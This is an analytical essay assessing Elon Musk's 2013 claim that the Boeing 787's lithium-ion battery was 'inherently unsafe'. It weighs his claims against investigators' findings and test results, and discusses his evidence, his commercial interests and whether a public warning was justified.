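Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX both built lithium-ion battery packs, and he offered to share what his engineers had learned. By his account, Boeing replied that the situation was "under control" (Skift's *Elon Musk to Boeing*). On 26 January he wrote on Twitter that he was corresponding with the 787's chief engineer, and soon afterwards he told Reuters that SpaceX's battery packs could help Boeing (Skift).

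Musk then emailed the aviation news site Flightglobal, calling the battery's design "inherently unsafe". The site published the email under the headline *Elon Musk*, and by 30 January other outlets were quoting it, including Business Insider in *ELON MUSK* (2013).

### How one failed cell can destroy a battery

Each 787 battery contained eight lithium-ion cells in two rows of four, inside an aluminium case. Plastic sheets separated the cells from one another and from the case.

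| | One cell | Whole battery |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal voltage | 3.7 V | 29.6 V |
| Capacity | 75 Ah | 75 Ah |
| Energy (voltage × capacity) | 0.28 kWh | 2.2 kWh |
| Weight | 2.7 kg | 28 kg |

Each cell contained three windings, rolled-up strips of coated copper and aluminium foil, in a flammable liquid. A thin plastic separator kept the two foils apart. If the foils touch, current rushes through the contact and heats it, which can melt more of the separator. Once the cell is hot enough, it enters thermal runaway, in which its own chemical reactions produce heat faster than the heat can escape.

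In a test for the NTSB, Underwriters Laboratories (UL) short-circuited one winding of a 787 battery cell. The cell reached about 66°C in 5 seconds and 260°C in 27 seconds, and peaked at about 320°C after a minute and a half. The separator in each cell melts at about 130°C, so a cell in thermal runaway can overheat its neighbours and send them into thermal runaway too.

### What Musk and the other critics said

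Mining Weekly's *Spacecraft, electric car designer warns on Boeing 787 battery design and layout* reprinted the main passages of Musk's email. He wrote that the cells were large and had too little space between them to stop a "domino effect", so it was "simply a matter of time before there are more incidents of this nature". He added that a large cell releases more energy when it fails and is harder to keep at an even temperature. Tesla's packs used thousands of small cells, each separated from the others.

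Mike Sinnett, the 787's chief project engineer, had told the same publication how Boeing designed for battery failure. "I design a cell to not fail and then assume it will," he said. He then designed the battery so that a failure in one cell would not spread to others, assumed that it would spread anyway, and designed the enclosure and the rest of the aircraft to withstand it.

Sinnett had design data, but the NTSB found that Boeing's safety assessment had not followed the approach he described. The assessment assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would make only that cell release smoke, without fire, and did not consider what would happen if this was wrong. In Boston, the failed battery had been powering the unit that supplied the aircraft's electricity, so the valves meant to send smoke overboard lost power and smoke entered the cabin.

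Donald Sadoway, a professor of materials chemistry at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discussed the battery in an interview on 25 January. He did not have the investigators' details, according to an account reprinted by the American Ceramic Society. He was surprised to see no cooling system, and proposed vents, forced airflow and a temperature sensor on every cell, followed by a test about 20% more demanding than normal use. He also suggested nickel-metal hydride, an older type of battery that would be heavier but less likely to burn.

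Some of this was good advice. The NTSB found that the battery had temperature sensors on only two of the metal bars connecting the cells, and it recommended monitoring each cell. Boeing later added vents to the case. But the cells were arranged in two rows of four, so every cell had a side facing the case, whereas Sadoway reportedly thought that only the two end cells could lose heat to the outside and that the other six heated one another.

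Sadoway also endorsed Musk's assessment, according to AirInsight. A forum post by the user ppl quotes him as saying "I would have used the same words". His support showed that an independent expert found the argument plausible, but it added little evidence because neither man had the investigators' data.

Lux Research, a technology research firm, criticised the battery's chemistry instead. It said Boeing had chosen lithium cobalt oxide, which stores a lot of energy but is prone to thermal runaway, over safer materials such as lithium iron phosphate. One of its analysts said Boeing was "now paying the price". The American Ceramic Society reported this while the cause was still under investigation. Lux had a reasonable point about the material's risks, but no evidence that another chemistry would have prevented these two failures. The NTSB's list of the changes Boeing later made does not include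 a new chemistry.

The same article quotes Sanjeev Mukerjee, a chemistry professor at Northeastern University, as telling the New York Times that whoever made the battery was "doing a really bad job". He said this before investigators had taken the Boston battery apart. The NTSB later criticised the manufacturer, GS Yuasa, for a process that could leave wrinkles and metal debris in cells, but it could not show that either had caused the failure.

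### How accurate was Musk?

Musk's email contained at least four claims, and the later evidence supports them to different degrees.

| Musk's claim | Later evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The large cells were too close together | The NTSB found the spacing and insulation insufficient | Largely right, though better insulation could make up for limited space |
| Heat from one cell could set off the others | Failure spread through both batteries | Right, but incomplete |
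| More such incidents were only a matter of time | Boeing changed the battery before the 787 flew passengers again; one cell failed in 2014 without setting off the rest | Reasonable for the original battery, wrong as an unconditional prediction |
| Packs with large cells have a fundamental safety problem | Boeing kept eight large cells and contained the 2014 failure | Too broad |

The best evidence on the first two claims comes from tests in which engineers drove a nail into one cell to short-circuit it. GS Yuasa did this once during development, in 2006. The failure did not spread, and Boeing relied heavily on that result. After the two incidents, UL and the Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB) repeated the experiment under different conditions. Some of the tests left out the ground wire that connects the battery case to the aircraft.

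| Test | Ground wire | Temperature | Did other cells fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 prototype | No | Typical for flight, about 10 to 15°C | No |
| UL | Yes | 11 to 14°C | No |
| UL | No | 70°C, the battery's upper limit | Yes, all of them |
| JTSB | Yes | 70°C | Yes |
| JTSB | Yes | 30°C | Yes |
| JTSB | No | 30°C | No |

The five later tests used the same battery model, but the failure spread in only three of them, so the spacing allowed spread but did not guarantee it. Temperature and the ground wire also affected whether the failure spread. In its recommendation to the FAA, JTSB (2014) concluded that cell 6 in the Takamatsu battery had very likely touched a metal brace, which allowed high currents to flow. More space might have prevented this contact too, but Musk mentioned only heat, and an engineer who knew only his explanation would not have thought to check the grounding.

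On the third claim, Musk had good reason to expect more failures even without a theory of the cause. Two batteries had failed within nine days in a fleet of 50 aircraft. The NTSB later reported that Boeing had predicted about one venting cell in 10 million flight hours, but the fleet had flown fewer than 52,000. At Boeing's rate, the expected number of failures by then was about 0.005 and the chance of two or more was about 1 in 75,000, so Boeing's estimate was almost certainly wrong.

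But "simply a matter of time" left out the possibility that Boeing would change the battery. Boeing added insulation around each cell, vents in the case, and a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The FAA required these changes in April 2013 before American 787s could resume flying, so nobody can know how soon the original battery would have failed again.

On 14 January 2014 a redesigned battery failed in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Narita airport, near Tokyo. One of its eight cells overheated and vented. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) found that the other seven kept their voltage, although the adjacent cell had some heat damage. The battery still supplied 27 volts, which the bureau considered enough for the aircraft to have continued flying. A cell had failed again, as Musk might have expected, but without the domino effect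 he had predicted. The 787 has stayed in service since, apparently without a second grounding over these batteries.

A 787 fire in London in 2013 began in a different kind of battery, inside an emergency locator transmitter, according to AeroInside's *ANA B788 near Takamatsu on Jan 16th 2013, battery problem*. The fire is therefore not evidence for or against Musk's criticism.

The fourth claim applied to far more than Boeing's battery. Green Car Reports pointed out that every modern plug-in electric car except Tesla's Model S used large cells, and that Nissan's Leaf had no recorded fires at the time. Musk was right that a large cell releases more energy, since a 787 cell held roughly 25 times as much as one of the small cells Tesla used. But a small-cell battery with the same total energy would need about 200 cells instead of eight. If each cell were equally likely to fail, a failure somewhere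 in the battery would be about 25 times as likely, though each failure would be easier to contain. Which design is safer depends on how reliable the cells are and how well the pack isolates them, and the NTSB did not compare the two designs.

### What caused the first short circuit?

The investigators explained the spread of the failure much better than its origin. The NTSB concluded that a short circuit inside cell 5 or cell 6 had started the Boston fire, but could not tell which cell or why, because the heat had destroyed much of the evidence. Japan's investigators identified cell 6 as the starting point at Takamatsu but did not name a specific cause, as FlightGlobal reported. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau could not explain the Narita failure either, even though seven of that battery's cells were largely intact.

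The possible causes included wrinkled foil, metal debris and lithium deposits. All three failures happened in January to aircraft based in Japan, so investigators also considered cold, but could not show how it would have caused a short circuit. UL found another possible cause when it simulated starts of the auxiliary power unit. A riveted joint in one cell reached 157°C, hot enough to melt the separator nearby, but the battery's sensors did not detect the heat.

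France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, disagreed with parts of the NTSB report. It accepted that a short circuit had set off the fire, but called this a "way point" instead of a root cause, and wanted the NTSB to state in its findings that the root cause was unknown. It also objected that the rivet test had drawn more power than Boeing's specification allowed. The BEA relied partly on tests by Thales, the French company responsible for the 787's power conversion system and one of the BEA's technical advisers. Thales therefore had an interest in the result, but another laboratory could check the objection about power.

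Musk's remark about uneven temperatures is the part of his email that comes closest to explaining how the failure began. The rivet test gives the remark some support by showing that part of a large cell can become dangerously hot unnoticed. But a bad joint is a different problem from heat trapped in the middle of a cell, and nobody has shown that either started these fires.

### Competence, evidence and interest

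Musk was qualified to discuss how to keep a failure from spreading through a battery, because his companies had to solve that problem in their own products. His expertise in certifying airliners was less obvious, but his main criticism did not depend on it.

Musk's evidence was weaker. On 24 January the NTSB's chair had presented photographs of the burnt Boston battery and an undamaged one (Hersman, 2013, *Investigative Update of Battery Fire*). She had also reported signs of thermal runaway and short-circuiting, but said that investigators did not know the root cause. The photographs and the news of a second failure were good reasons to ask whether the cells were too close together, but Musk would have needed test results to know whether the insulation made up for the lack of space. He may have learned more from his correspondence with Boeing, but in the published passages of his email he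 does not say what he had seen.

Musk also had two commercial interests in the answer. SpaceX was a rival of Boeing, and Tesla was the only car maker building its packs from small cells. The published passages disclose neither interest. Most readers would have known that Musk ran Tesla, but fewer would have realised that criticising large cells in general also meant criticising nearly all of Tesla's competitors. His offer of help could also have led to business for SpaceX, although there is no evidence that he asked Boeing for money.

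Musk contacted Boeing before criticising the battery in public, which is more than Engineer T did in NSPE's Case 25-5. If Boeing told him that everything was under control, he had some reason to think a private warning would achieve nothing. But the published accounts do not mention him contacting the NTSB or the FAA. His advice would have been more useful to those agencies than to newspaper readers, because the NTSB was examining the battery and the FAA would decide when the 787 could fly.

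### Was a public warning still useful?

With the fleet grounded, a warning could protect passengers only by keeping the 787 from returning to service with the same fault. The threshold rule gives how probable a hazard must be (*p*) to justify a warning. This depends on the harm a false alarm would do (*C*), the harm the hazard could cause (*L*) and how much speaking publicly raises the chance of preventing that harm (*a*).

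Suppose the harm from flying with an unsafe battery until the final report would be 100, in arbitrary units. Suppose also that in late January there was a 5% chance that the FAA would allow such flights without outside pressure, so *L* is 5. Let *C* be 2 for a warning about the 787 battery, and 5 for a claim about every large-cell pack, because that claim could also hurt other manufacturers. The probabilities in the last column are guesses about what an informed outsider might have believed.

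| Statement | *C* | *L* | *a* | Threshold | Assumed *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A failure can spread through the 787 battery, said on 10 January with the fleet flying | 2 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| The same, said in late January, if investigators had not considered it | 2 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| The same, said in late January, if investigators were already studying it | 2 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.9 |
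| All packs with large cells are unsafe, said in late January | 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.3 |

The third row is closest to what happened, since the NTSB had already announced signs of thermal runaway. On these numbers, Musk's narrower claim was probably true but not worth making as a public warning, and his broader claim fails by a wide margin.

The result for the narrower claim depends heavily on how much an outsider trusted the FAA. The agency had approved the original battery, so a sceptic might have put the chance of another mistake at 50% instead of 5%. *L* would then be 50, the threshold in the third row would fall to 0.80, and the warning would be justified. The NTSB later found that the FAA had never required a test of thermal runaway before certifying the 787, which gives the sceptic some support. But the FAA's order of 16 January had already barred the aircraft from flying until Boeing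 changed the battery system or took other action the agency approved, which is a reason to prefer the 5% estimate.

In early February Boeing was reportedly considering more space between the cells, and a Musk fan site treated this as vindication. Boeing's interest in wider spacing is weak evidence that Musk influenced the redesign, because its engineers had two burnt batteries to learn from and an obvious reason to separate the cells.

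### What Musk could have said

Musk could have made the same technical point using only what was public that week:

> **29 January 2013.** Two Boeing 787 batteries failed this month. I have seen photographs of one of them and of an undamaged battery, but no drawings or test results. The battery has eight large cells packed closely together, and I am concerned that one overheating cell can set off the others. The damage fits that explanation, but a fault outside the cells might have overheated several at once. Neither the NTSB nor I yet know what started the failures. Before the 787 carries passengers again, Boeing should make one cell fail in a fully charged battery, installed as it is on the aircraft, and show the FAA that the others survive. If it has already done that, I would worry less about the spacing. I run SpaceX, which competes with Boeing, and Tesla, which uses small cells and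 could benefit if people lose confidence in large ones. I have offered Boeing my help and am sending this to the NTSB.

This version leaves out "inherently unsafe" because photographs could not show that every version of the design would be unsafe. It also drops the prediction and the comparison with small cells, since neither would have helped the FAA decide whether to let planes fly with this battery.

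The request for a test is the most useful addition. Boeing could have answered that GS Yuasa had already done one in 2006 and that the failure had not spread. But that test used a prototype without the ground wire, so asking for a test of the battery "installed as it is on the aircraft" would have exposed that difference. Musk did not need to know about the ground wire to ask for this. In May 2014 the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop much the same test, adding that it should use the conditions likely to produce the worst result.

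### Was Musk right to say it?

The best defence of Musk's conduct is that he knew the subject, approached Boeing first and went public only after a reply he found dismissive. He criticised a design and gave technical reasons other engineers could examine, without calling anyone negligent or incompetent. Boeing was a party to the investigation and could say little about the evidence, so the public had few other sources of informed criticism. Passengers would also have to decide whether to trust the 787 when it returned to service.

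The strongest argument against him is that he stated a plausible concern as a settled fact, did not say what evidence he lacked, and extended the concern to a class of products that competed with his own. The aircraft were grounded, so he had time to write to the investigators and check his wording. His fame made the omissions worse, because newspapers around the world repeated "inherently unsafe" and few readers could judge whether it was true.

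Musk was entitled to raise the problem publicly, but he did it carelessly. The NTSB's findings show that he understood an important weakness in the battery. He should still have disclosed his interests and the limits of his evidence, because readers in January 2013 needed that information to decide how far to believe him.
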